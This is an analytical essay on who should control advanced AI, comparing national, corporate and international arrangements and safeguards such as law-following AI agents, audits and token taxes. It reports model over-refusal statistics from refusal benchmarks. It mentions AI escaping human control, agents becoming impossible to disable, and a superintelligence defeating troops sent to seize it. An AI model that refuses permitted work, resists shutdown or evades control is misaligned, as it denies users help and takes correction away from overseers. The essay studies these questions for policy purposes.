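| One national project | The president and his appointees | Staff with clearances, perhaps a few legislators | Congress, by cutting off money, and the courts, slowly | The executive uses it to escape its own checks |
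| Several regulated companies | Company boards, within legal limits | Regulators, outside testers and, to some extent, rivals | The regulator, subject to the courts | Competition outruns the rules, or officials bend them for friends |
| Companies with little oversight | Chief executives and large investors | Employees, and anyone the company invites | Hardly anyone, until harm occurs | A serious accident, or a company too powerful to regulate |
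| An international body | Member governments, by an agreed voting rule | Members and their inspectors | A blocking group of members, or the host country | Deadlock, or seizure by the host country |

The United States is somewhere between the two company arrangements. It has a few state laws on AI, but its only national agreement on safety is voluntary.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a government project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture that worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, so the project wouldn't necessarily mean nationalisation. Congress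 would fund it, and a few hundred core researchers would work at a secure site. Companies could develop civilian uses later, as Boeing did when it built the 707 airliner after its military bombers.

He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he argues that democracies decided long ago that elected governments, not private executives, should command such weapons. He adds that the courts, laws and military traditions that restrain the government have lasted for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

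Aschenbrenner also thinks only a state can protect the technology. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. He doubts a company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal them, whereas a government can vet researchers, monitor them constantly and defend data centers against attack. He expects China to compete hard, so the United States would need a clear lead to have time for safety work. If tests of a new model gave ambiguous results, someone would have to decide whether to delay for three months while a rival caught up. He would rather leave that decision to an official chain of command than to startups competing for customers.

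A later version puts even more weight on theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the leading American developers are all "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. It cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It concedes that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

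These are serious arguments, and the one about authority doesn't depend on any forecast. But Aschenbrenner's confidence in the government's existing checks is hard to reconcile with his own view of what AI will do. He counts generals who refuse illegal orders among those checks, but he also warns that a company's chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have automated most of their jobs by then. A president with the same technology could do without many of the generals. Aschenbrenner says the country will need a government project whichever administration is in office, but the recent fall in V-Dem's rating of Congress suggests that the value of the checks he relies on depends on the administration.

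Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's essay rests its claim of imminent AGI on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, having launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. By December 2026 there was no merged national project, though the administration had asked Congress for money to build its own AI infrastructure.

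### Would one project be safer than several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, compares one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power. It concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but that it is probably harmful because it would concentrate power.

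A merger would remove most of the competition between Western companies, and with it some of the pressure to neglect safety. It would also remove some of the competition to look responsible, which leads companies to publish safety research and examine their rivals' systems.

Merging the American companies into one project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose separate American companies would build AGI in 36 months and China in 48, a lead of 12 months. If merging the companies' computing power cut the American time to 30 months, the lead would grow to 18, and the project could spend the extra six on safety. But if China responded by merging its own developers and cut its time to 40 months, the lead would shrink to 10. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder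 to pause, even with a longer lead.

Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer separate systems to defend and the full help of the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might employ more people who could leak or spy than several smaller companies. Merging companies into one project might therefore protect models better against criminals and small states than against China, which has the strongest motive and the most resources. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

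The note finds that one project and several differ most clearly in their effect on who holds power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, such as secretly training its models to be loyal to one person. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work much more closely with the White House, because a president can supervise one project in far more detail than five. Legislators could write checks into its charter, but a national project could drop its obligations to share whenever the policy changed, whereas a company has to sell its products to survive.

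The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives this argument mixed support. The presence of several AI developers made it easier for Anthropic to refuse publicly, but it also let the Pentagon turn to OpenAI the same day.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that a single project is coming anyway, so it is better to start early and design it well. Forethought agrees that an early start would be better if centralisation were inevitable, but doubts that it is. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships, and rising costs need not leave only one developer. If AGI costs each developer $100 billion to train and earns $250 billion in total, two companies that split the revenue equally would each earn $125 billion and make a profit. If it earns only $150 billion, each would get $75 billion and lose money, so only one company could develop it profitably. *An AI Manhattan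 Project is Not Inevitable* challenges the nuclear comparison by questioning whether AI development has a difficult step that the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software that lets a model plan and use tools doesn't qualify, because a few engineers at the writer's company built a version in months.

Forethought lists ways its conclusion could be wrong. Good security might be possible only in one place, regulation might fail to slow the companies, or China might lack the chips to respond. Forethought also puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks that risk is 50% could accept a greater danger of dictatorship in exchange for a more careful project. Forethought finds that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than the arrangements themselves do. For example, a central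 project might only train and test models, then share them with private companies that would compete to adapt and sell them.

### Leaving AI to the companies

The best argument for light regulation is that officials don't know enough to write good rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for its future models, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of its compliance work, while the list omitted some of the largest risks. Congress may need years to correct such mistakes in a law, whereas a company can revise its policy quickly. Light regulation also keeps power away from a government that might abuse it.

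However, a company can acquire powers like those of a state. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army. The British Parliament first tried to regulate the company in 1773 and did not take over its territories until 1858. A legislature that waits for proof that a company has become too powerful may then struggle to control it, particularly if the company's AI is better than the government's.

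Amodei now wants rules modelled on aviation safety. An independent tester would examine every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only over these risks, and the rules would include protection against political favouritism. Under such a law, officials could not have openly used a safety power to punish Anthropic for its contract terms.

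Dario Amodei is equally worried about governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he ranks China's ruling party as the actor most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power, followed by democracies with advanced AI. He supports arming democracies against autocracies because he sees no other way to defend them. But AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could bypass the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own people, and he notes that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. The Decoder sums up his main worry about autonomous weapons as too few "fingers on the button". He concludes in the policy essay that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks.

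Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion. A national project would absorb his company, while a testing regime would let it keep selling its models. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and the company has sought military work. Anthropic could also afford mandatory tests more easily than a new competitor could, although the size threshold would exempt developers of small models. But his plan would let the government block Anthropic's own products, and few chief executives ask for that. People with no stake in Anthropic also argue that both sides need checks. His interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the details of his plan, such as where he would set the threshold and who would do the testing, than to doubt the need for checks.

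### An international body

Aschenbrenner's argument about elections doesn't address the people a national project could affect in other countries. An American election gives a president authority over Americans, but Germans and Indians have no vote in it. Forethought suggests that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In that case, most of the people it governed would have had no say in choosing it.

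The proposals for sharing control differ mainly in how much governments would own together. Aschenbrenner wants a close alliance of democracies to develop superintelligence and offer its peaceful benefits to other countries that give up their own projects. Amodei prefers a looser coalition whose members share chips, safety standards and defence but keep full authority over their own affairs. Forethought has studied a model based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with a majority, but it accepted a smaller share of the votes in the permanent agreements of the early 1970s.

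Rose Hadshar of Forethought told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that she is sceptical of both a Manhattan Project and an international institution that does all the development itself. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill are more enthusiastic about an Intelsat-style body that would hire several competing developers. This would keep some of the benefits of competition while giving other countries a vote. The idea is at an early stage. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English but is labelled a work in progress.

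Nuclear history is discouraging for plans to share control of advanced AI among countries. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the bomb, as a model for an alliance of democracies. But Congress ended most of that cooperation in 1946 with a law on atomic secrecy, when almost none of its members had heard of the agreement. An ally would therefore want a treaty that the legislature had approved. It would also want some of the data centers on its own soil, because a country that hosted them all could ignore any vote it lost.

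An international body would probably be the hardest of the four for voters to hold to account. A citizen who disliked its decisions could at most vote against a national government that held a few per cent of the body's votes. Such a body might still be the best protection against a single country's president, because he would need the consent of people he can't dismiss.

### The narrow corridor

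In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and roughly balanced. A state that is too weak to keep order or protect rights is what they call an absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. One that is too strong for society to restrain is a despotic Leviathan. On a graph with the state's power on one axis and society's on the other, the corridor is a band that runs up the middle. A country can therefore have a much more capable government without losing its freedom, provided that citizens, courts and the press gain strength at a similar rate.

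Bullock and colleagues apply this to AGI and argue that it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Cheaper monitoring strengthens the state and changes how laws work in practice. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police mostly ignore this when people do it. A state that could detect every such offence would be enforcing rules that lawmakers expected to be applied with some leniency. But companies, citizens and criminals could also adopt AGI faster than government agencies. They might use it to hide money, create false identities or organise an insurgency, and officials who couldn't follow what was happening would lose control.

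More state capacity isn't always a threat to liberty. Bullock and colleagues point out that the IRS's automated audits fall heavily on poor families partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

Under the corridor framework, Aschenbrenner and Forethought can both have valid concerns. A single national project would strengthen the state much more than society, while companies with little oversight could leave the state too weak. The framework's weakness is that nobody can measure the corridor's width in advance. If a country loses its freedom, one can always say afterwards that it left the corridor, so the theory needs evidence that would show a country leaving as it happens.

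### Which way is a country moving?

The signs in this table are inferences from the framework, and each is something that a researcher could track over several years.

| What to watch | The state is becoming too strong | The state is becoming too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | The executive has them, but courts, legislators and defendants don't | Companies or criminals have them, and no agency can test or match them |
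| Obedience to rulings | Officials ignore judges who rule against them | Companies ignore regulators at no cost |
| Knowledge | Agencies learn more about citizens and publish less about themselves | Agencies know only what developers choose to tell them |
| Enforcement | Police pursue critics for offences that others get away with | Serious crimes that rely on AI go unpunished |

By these signs, the United States moved in both directions in 2026. Executive Order 14438 and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic point to a stronger executive, although it is reassuring that the government did not seek an emergency stay after losing to Anthropic in California. The White House Accord, which no court can enforce, points to a weak state.

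A government can be very strong against an individual immigrant or protester and weak against a company worth a trillion dollars. A single national score would hide both failures, so it is better to assess the government's power separately over citizens, companies and other parts of the state. The trend also matters more than any one incident, since an emergency order may lapse and a new agency may take years to hire competent testers.

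### Would superintelligence end democracy whoever held it?

Some people think the choice between these arrangements makes little difference, because anyone who controlled a superintelligence could defeat all opposition. Suppose a Pentagon research agency built the first one and the head of the programme decided to keep it. He could refuse an order from Congress to hand it over, and if the president sent troops to seize the data centers, the system could defeat them. Democracy would then continue only as long as he allowed it, and the same would be true if a company's chief executive or a president controlled the system.

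They see two possible solutions. AI progress might be slow enough, and access wide enough, that nobody gets far ahead. Or the AI system might refuse orders that violate people's rights, if the law requires its developers to train it to do so, in public view, before they become too powerful to regulate.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether one group could get so far ahead before anybody responded. Critics expect rivals to catch up and power to stay contested. A new system would also need chips, electricity and cooling, which opponents could cut off in its early days. Forethought takes the danger of a decisive lead seriously but thinks governments could make one very unlikely. For instance, they could make the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, to limit its lead.

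Power can be contested without being democratic, however. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 limited him considerably, but most people in England had no say in what the barons did. Several companies and agencies with superintelligence could likewise restrain one another while ignoring voters. In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar describes a future America that still holds elections. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People go along with this because they are getting richer, and it could happen without a coup or a single winner.

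### The case for not building it yet

If no arrangement can safely hold superintelligence, one answer is not to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The condition of public support matters because, under it, building superintelligence requires public consent, whereas most participants in the debate about national projects assume the decision to build has already been made.

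The main objection to banning superintelligence is that China or a secret project might build it anyway. Enforcing a ban would require inspectors and probably close monitoring of advanced chips, so the ban would itself need a capable state or an international body. But large data centers are relatively few and easy to find, and watching them would be much less intrusive than monitoring people's messages and movements. Whether a ban could hold depends on how much computing power superintelligence needs. If better software eventually let someone build it on a small number of ordinary chips, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere.

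A ban on superintelligence would also not restrict existing AI. Today's models already make mass surveillance cheap, and an automated force doesn't have to be smarter than people to carry out an unlawful order. Waiting would therefore do much more to guard against a sudden loss of democracy to an unbeatable system than against gradual authoritarian drift.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of this argument is about facts. Aschenbrenner accepts that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly than he expects, so evidence about its speed could change his mind. He thinks a lead of months could decide a war. Amodei's example of marines fighting medieval swordsmen assumes a lag of three years, which would leave far more time to respond. Governments could use skilled attackers now to test whether companies can protect their models against a state.

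Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if several companies hold advanced AI, there is a 10% chance that an authoritarian rival comes to dominate the world and a 2% chance of dictatorship at home, and that these can't both happen. A single project lowers the first risk but raises the second.

| | Several companies | One project | One project, if China also speeds up |
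|---|---|---|---|
| Domination by a foreign autocracy | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Dictatorship at home | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Score if both are equally bad (lower is better) | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Score if dictatorship at home is twice as bad | 14 | 15 | 17 |

Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should prefer the single project unless China responds by speeding up, but anyone who considers dictatorship at home twice as bad as the other outcome should prefer several companies whether or not China speeds up. People in Estonia or Taiwan might reasonably weigh the dangers differently from Americans, because the weighting is a value judgment that intelligence reports can't settle.

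People who are unsure of the numbers have a reason to favor keeping several companies for now, because a government can merge them later but might be unable to break up a project that had become more powerful than the rest of the state. Aschenbrenner would reply that by then China will have stolen the models. If he is right, the urgent task is to protect the models, and the government could start by requiring strict security at every leading developer without controlling what they build.

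## Safeguards against abuse by the government itself

Keeping several AI companies in business does little for citizens if the government can buy from all of them and use the products as it likes, so a democratic state with advanced AI also needs limits on its own conduct. The table shows which failure each limit addresses, what it assumes, and whether the government it binds could remove it. These entries are judgements, and they fit the United States best.

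| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it assumes | Could the government remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Software obeys where officials might have refused | The law forbids the abuse, and the system understands the law | Yes, if the executive controls the system's training or instructions |
| Limits in statute | The law permits the abuse | Someone can discover a breach and act on it | Only with a legislative majority, though it may disobey |
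| Authorization by several people or branches | One person acts alone | The people who approve are independent and well informed | Often, by appointing friends |
| Several suppliers | One company's flaw or refusal affects everything | The suppliers' systems really differ | Yes, by using only the most obliging one |
| Published behaviour rules | Outsiders don't know what a model should refuse | The rules also apply to government versions | Yes, by ordering a special version |
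| Independent auditors | Abuse stays secret | They can see the records, and someone acts on their findings | Often, by dismissing them |
| Whistleblower channels | Auditors miss the abuse | Some people still know what the system does | Partly, by punishing those who speak |
| Technical staff for legislatures and courts | Overseers can't understand the evidence | They can obtain the evidence | Not alone, but a legislature can abolish its own staff |
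| Taxes on AI use | The state no longer needs citizens' money | The revenue depends on citizens | With a legislative majority |

### What law-following AI would have to do

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should be loyal to the officials they work for, but only within the law. They define an agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. It must refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, so an agent told to find a tax cheat could not hack his accountant's email. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law for its user whenever it expects to get away with it.

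The agent would not have to obey every law perfectly. O'Keefe and his co-authors care most about the constitution, the central parts of criminal law and the basic rules on causing harm to others. They accept that an agent, like a human official, might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal when the law is uncertain. Hernandez Delgado (2025) writes in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the proposal's main innovation is giving AI agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person.

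Besides Veitch's doubt that sanctions can deter software, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives two practical reasons why punishing AI might not work. Companies may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, and it may become impossible to disable very capable agents.

Citizens could also lose the ability to sue over government abuse. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who insulted a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The American law that allows such suits applies only to a "person", the medical staff might not be liable because the system deceived them, and the state itself may be immune.

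Because punishment works so poorly on AI agents, one proposal is to make them pass a test before they take on sensitive government work, much as the FBI generally won't employ convicted felons. Researchers have started to write questions that such a test could use. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, including election manipulation, surveillance and the suppression of opponents, and another 144 to test whether models still refuse reworded requests. A supplier could train a model to pass any test the supplier had seen, so examiners would have to keep writing new questions.

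### An order to list protesters

Suppose several thousand people protest peacefully outside a federal building on a Saturday. On Monday, an official at a federal police agency tells an AI agent to list everyone who was there. The agent can search licence-plate records, social media posts and driving-licence photos.

The agent would first have to find the relevant law. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. It allows such records if a statute or the person concerned expressly authorises them, or if they are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. So the agent needs to know why the official wants the list.

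| What the official says | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| He gives no reason, or wants to know who the troublemakers are | Refuse, and explain which law forbids the list |
| Someone set fire to a police car at 21:40 | Look for people who were near the car at that time, and leave out everyone else |
| He asks for the licence plates first, then the owners' names, then their posts | Ask about the purpose before linking the records |
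| He attaches a Justice Department opinion that the whole movement is a terrorist threat | This depends on whose interpretation of the law binds the agent |

Refusing every request that mentions a protest is not a solution, because it would obstruct legitimate investigations, such as the search for an arsonist. A request made in steps is harder to handle if an official divides the steps among several agents, so a person or system needs to see the whole task.

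Refusal alone would not protect the protesters either, because the official could ask a human analyst or an older program instead. He would be taking a much greater risk if the refusal automatically went into a record that an inspector or a judge could read.

### Who decides what unclear law means

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because most people already accept the courts' authority. The prediction would have to be about the law itself, so an agent could not treat a crime as legal because it expected the president to pardon it or knew the judge took bribes.

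The protest example shows the main difficulty with this method. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people sued to stop the US Army from collecting information on civilians' political activity. The Supreme Court rejected the case five to four because the mere existence of the surveillance had not harmed them in a way that allowed them to sue. An agent that asked only whether a court would stop the list might conclude that no court would hear the case. O'Keefe and his co-authors recognise that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to come before a judge. The agent would have to predict how a court would rule if it could hear the case, often with few precedents to guide it.

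Relying on courts also gives individual judges more power. If one district judge could change the behaviour of every government agent in the country, his mistakes would spread immediately and he would face immense pressure. The article suggests that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

### When the executive has its own legal opinion

The American president's interpretation of the law binds everyone below him in the executive branch. He usually leaves legal interpretation to the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel, which reviews all proposed executive orders for legality, according to the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel*. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that earlier presidents very rarely settled legal questions themselves and accepted that an administration lawyer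 would sometimes block a policy. In February 2025, President Trump issued an order making his and the attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". That month, his defense secretary dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force.

If such opinions also bound AI agents, a president could get around the agents' refusals by having a loyal lawyer write a memo, as John Yoo did for Stellar Wind. But if agents could ignore the opinions, a law requiring the executive to use those agents might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave this question open.

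The Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Watergate, makes a president's official records public property and requires the White House to preserve them. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the act unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026). A few days later, the White House counsel replaced the act with his own guidance. The guidance covered only emails and text messages and appeared to leave out disappearing chats, according to *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026).

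On 20 May, Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff, but not the president or vice president, to follow it (CBS News, *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*). He also told the staff not to rely on the Justice Department's opinion (Law & Crime, *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*). In October, appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his records ends (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

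Suppose an AI agent had managed those records during the seven weeks between the opinion and the ruling, and an official had told it to delete a batch of messages. If the agent had been bound by the opinion, it would have deleted them, and no later ruling could have restored them. It would probably have kept them if it had instead acted on a prediction of how the courts would rule, because Supreme Court precedent supported Congress's power over such records.

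One workable compromise would let the executive's opinion bind the agent until a court rules, except where the action is irreversible or affects people's basic rights. The agent would keep the messages and refuse to list the protesters, but it would apply the president's reading of an obscure procurement rule. Congress would have to write the exceptions into law, because the executive would define them too narrowly.

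Presidential records may become more important. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects an AI model built around the Oval Office that could reshape both decisions and record-keeping. A log of everything a president had asked such a model would be very useful to an investigator, if the White House were required to keep it.

### Abuses that the law permits

Law-following AI addresses illegal orders, but much authoritarian drift is legal or at least looks legal. For example, such AI would not have stopped Viktor Orbán from lowering the judges' retirement age, because his parliament had passed the law.

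Today's models sometimes refuse more than the law requires. *PowerBench* (2026) includes a request from the head of a national records commission, who wants a coming reform of the commission's charter to give him a citizens' assembly's power to settle disputed public facts. Of 24 models, 18 refused to help. Lobbying for a charter change is usually legal, so a model that followed only the law might have helped.

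Someone who wants to stop would-be autocrats may prefer a standard stricter than the law. The argument for relying on the law instead is that voters have some control over it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that democratically passed laws are a much more legitimate constraint than moral principles from outside the law. Laws also come from a known set of sources, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

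Models that respect rules can also help a bad government. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that did not deserve compliance, for example because they were unjust or came from an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping would not have been dangerous. The study did not test how models respond to orders from officials. But if training makes models defer to rules in general, they may refuse to help a citizen get round an unlawful ban on protest and still help the official enforcing it.

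### Limits in statute and shared decisions

If the law permits an abuse, the direct remedy is to change the law. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. Officers stopped running these searches themselves, but some later asked police in neighbouring cities to run them. A law that bans agencies from compiling lists of protesters should therefore also ban them from buying such lists or borrowing them from other agencies.

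Requiring several people to approve a decision protects against one person acting alone. For example, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates web addresses, holds a master key that computers use to check that address records are genuine. Since 2010, its staff have been able to use the key only when at least three of seven outside volunteers from different countries are present. This arrangement can cause delays, as in 2020, when a safe would not open and everyone had to wait several days for a locksmith.

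A state could apply the same idea to changes in what its AI agents will refuse. New instructions for every AI police agent in the country might need approval from the agency, an inspector and someone appointed by the legislature. Without such a rule, an executive that disliked a refusal could have the model retrained. These changes are rare enough that a delay of a few days would seldom matter, whereas requiring three signatures for every police search would halt police work. The rule would offer little protection if the president could dismiss all three people.

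### Several suppliers, and rules that apply to all versions

NASA paid both Boeing and SpaceX to build spacecraft for its astronauts. When Boeing's craft developed faults in 2024, two astronauts had to stay on the space station until a SpaceX craft brought them home in March 2025. A second AI supplier would protect an army in the same way if the first supplier's model failed or the first supplier withdrew.

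A government that uses AI models from two companies could better protect citizens by requiring both models to approve sensitive actions, such as an arrest warrant application, instead of keeping the second model as a substitute for when the first refuses. Suppose that each model independently refuses 90% of unlawful orders. If an official can use whichever model complies, 19% of unlawful orders get through, compared with 10% if there is only one supplier. If both models must agree, only 1% get through. Real models learn from much the same data, so their mistakes would overlap and the benefit would be smaller.

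With published rules of conduct, outsiders can know what a model should refuse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much, which the company's published rules already prohibited. The public could notice the problem because millions of people were using the model.

Few outsiders can test the version of an AI model supplied to a government. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that instructs the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers the models the company offers to the general public, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A legislature could require suppliers to apply their public rules to government versions and list every exception. Suppliers could publish most of these exceptions, and a committee with security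 clearances could review the others.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police system for predicting crime was among those that failed. The court's members keep their posts until they retire, so a minister who dislikes a report cannot dismiss them.

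American inspectors general are easier to remove. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without doing so. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, partly because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. An auditor of government AI would be much safer in an office that answers to the legislature.

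Auditors mostly examine programmes they know about. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former army captain, revealed that the army had plain-clothes agents watching political protests across the United States. Senator Sam Ervin held hearings, and the army cut back the surveillance. Ervin then sponsored the Privacy Act, which includes the rule on First Amendment records. Pyle's disclosure is part of the reason the official in the example would be breaking the law.

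Pyle had left the army when he published his account in a magazine, but someone who still has a secret job needs a legal way to report abuse. In August 2019 an intelligence official used one to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The acting intelligence chief at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told legislators that it existed. The House impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months after the acquittal.

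Employees of AI companies may also see abuse. A 2025 California law protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it was not written for an engineer who learns that the police are using a model to track a politician. If a government fully automates an office, no staff remain there to report abuse. When it automates a sensitive office, it could keep a few people there to review what the AI agents do, with a legal right to take their concerns to legislators.

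### Legislatures and courts with their own experts

Congress had its own technical advisers for two decades in the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1983 the office reported little evidence to support using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them this way. In 1995 a new majority in Congress chose to give up this expertise, closing the office to save about $20 million a year.

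Courts can also call on experts. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has been able to appoint outsiders who know about privacy or technology and can challenge the government's case. With their help, a judge found in 2018 that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were inadequate. The bureau appealed and lost, and then had to record its reason for looking up an American before it could read the messages it found.

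An AI system that wrote a million log entries a day would overwhelm a few experts, so legislators and judges would need their own AI to search the logs. They would also need a contract that the executive could not cancel, preferably with a different supplier from the one they were investigating. None of this helps if they can't obtain the logs. In August 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege may sometimes cover the president's communications with private advisers, according to Just Security's *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (2026). A president who took advice from an AI company's chief executive might use that opinion to keep their exchanges from Congress.

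### Taxes on AI use

Fiscal proposals aim instead to give governments a continuing reason to care about their citizens. Irwin and colleagues recommend research on a "token tax", a surcharge on the text that a model reads and writes for a customer. At a rate of 10%, a dollar's worth of tokens would bring in ten cents. The cloud company running the model would check the developer's token count and report the tax due. If it could not verify the count, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, or as a last resort have someone inspect the model directly. The customer's country would receive the money, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

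The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. Like other consumption taxes, it would therefore keep the government dependent on what people spend. But it would exempt a company that buys AI to replace its accountants, even though replacing workers is the reason for the tax. Extending it to businesses would raise more, but much of the revenue would then come through a few cloud companies, and the government would look more like an oil state.

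Enforcement is also uncertain because customers could run models on their own computers, where no cloud company counts the tokens. Falling prices could also reduce revenue. If the price of tokens fell by 90% and people used five times as many, a 10% tax would bring in half as much as before. Irwin and his co-authors also consider whether countries with leading AI companies could veto such taxes. Canada's experience suggests they might, since it abandoned a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

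Even a successful tax would not determine who controls the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In a 1999 referendum, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Irwin and his co-authors want governments to pass token taxes while they still have an incentive to. A later government without that incentive could repeal the tax or keep the revenue, unless voters could still stop it.

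### Speed, legitimacy and defiance

O'Keefe and colleagues think perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that tests would delay a government's use of AI agents. An agent might also misread the laws of war and refuse a lawful order in battle, and people could die as a result.

Delays caused by safeguards are much more harmful abroad than at home. A missile defence system has seconds to respond, while a judge has time to review a request for a list of protesters. The state could therefore apply the strictest safeguards to actions against its own residents and allow commanders more freedom against foreign forces. For domestic emergencies, American surveillance law offers a model, under which the attorney general can approve urgent surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days.

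A second objection is that unelected designers would be setting limits on elected leaders. Requiring agents to follow enacted law only partly answers this objection. As O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings, someone must decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Someone must also decide how strictly the agent applies rules that people never expected the state to enforce perfectly. Unelected civil servants make such choices every day, but a designer's choice would apply to every case at once. Legislators should therefore decide which laws bind the agents and how much legal risk the agents may take, and designers should publish the choices that remain.

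A harder objection to answer is that rules fail when those in power ignore them. The inspectors general lost their jobs despite their legal protections. None of these safeguards will stop a leader who controls the legislature, the courts and the people who train the models.

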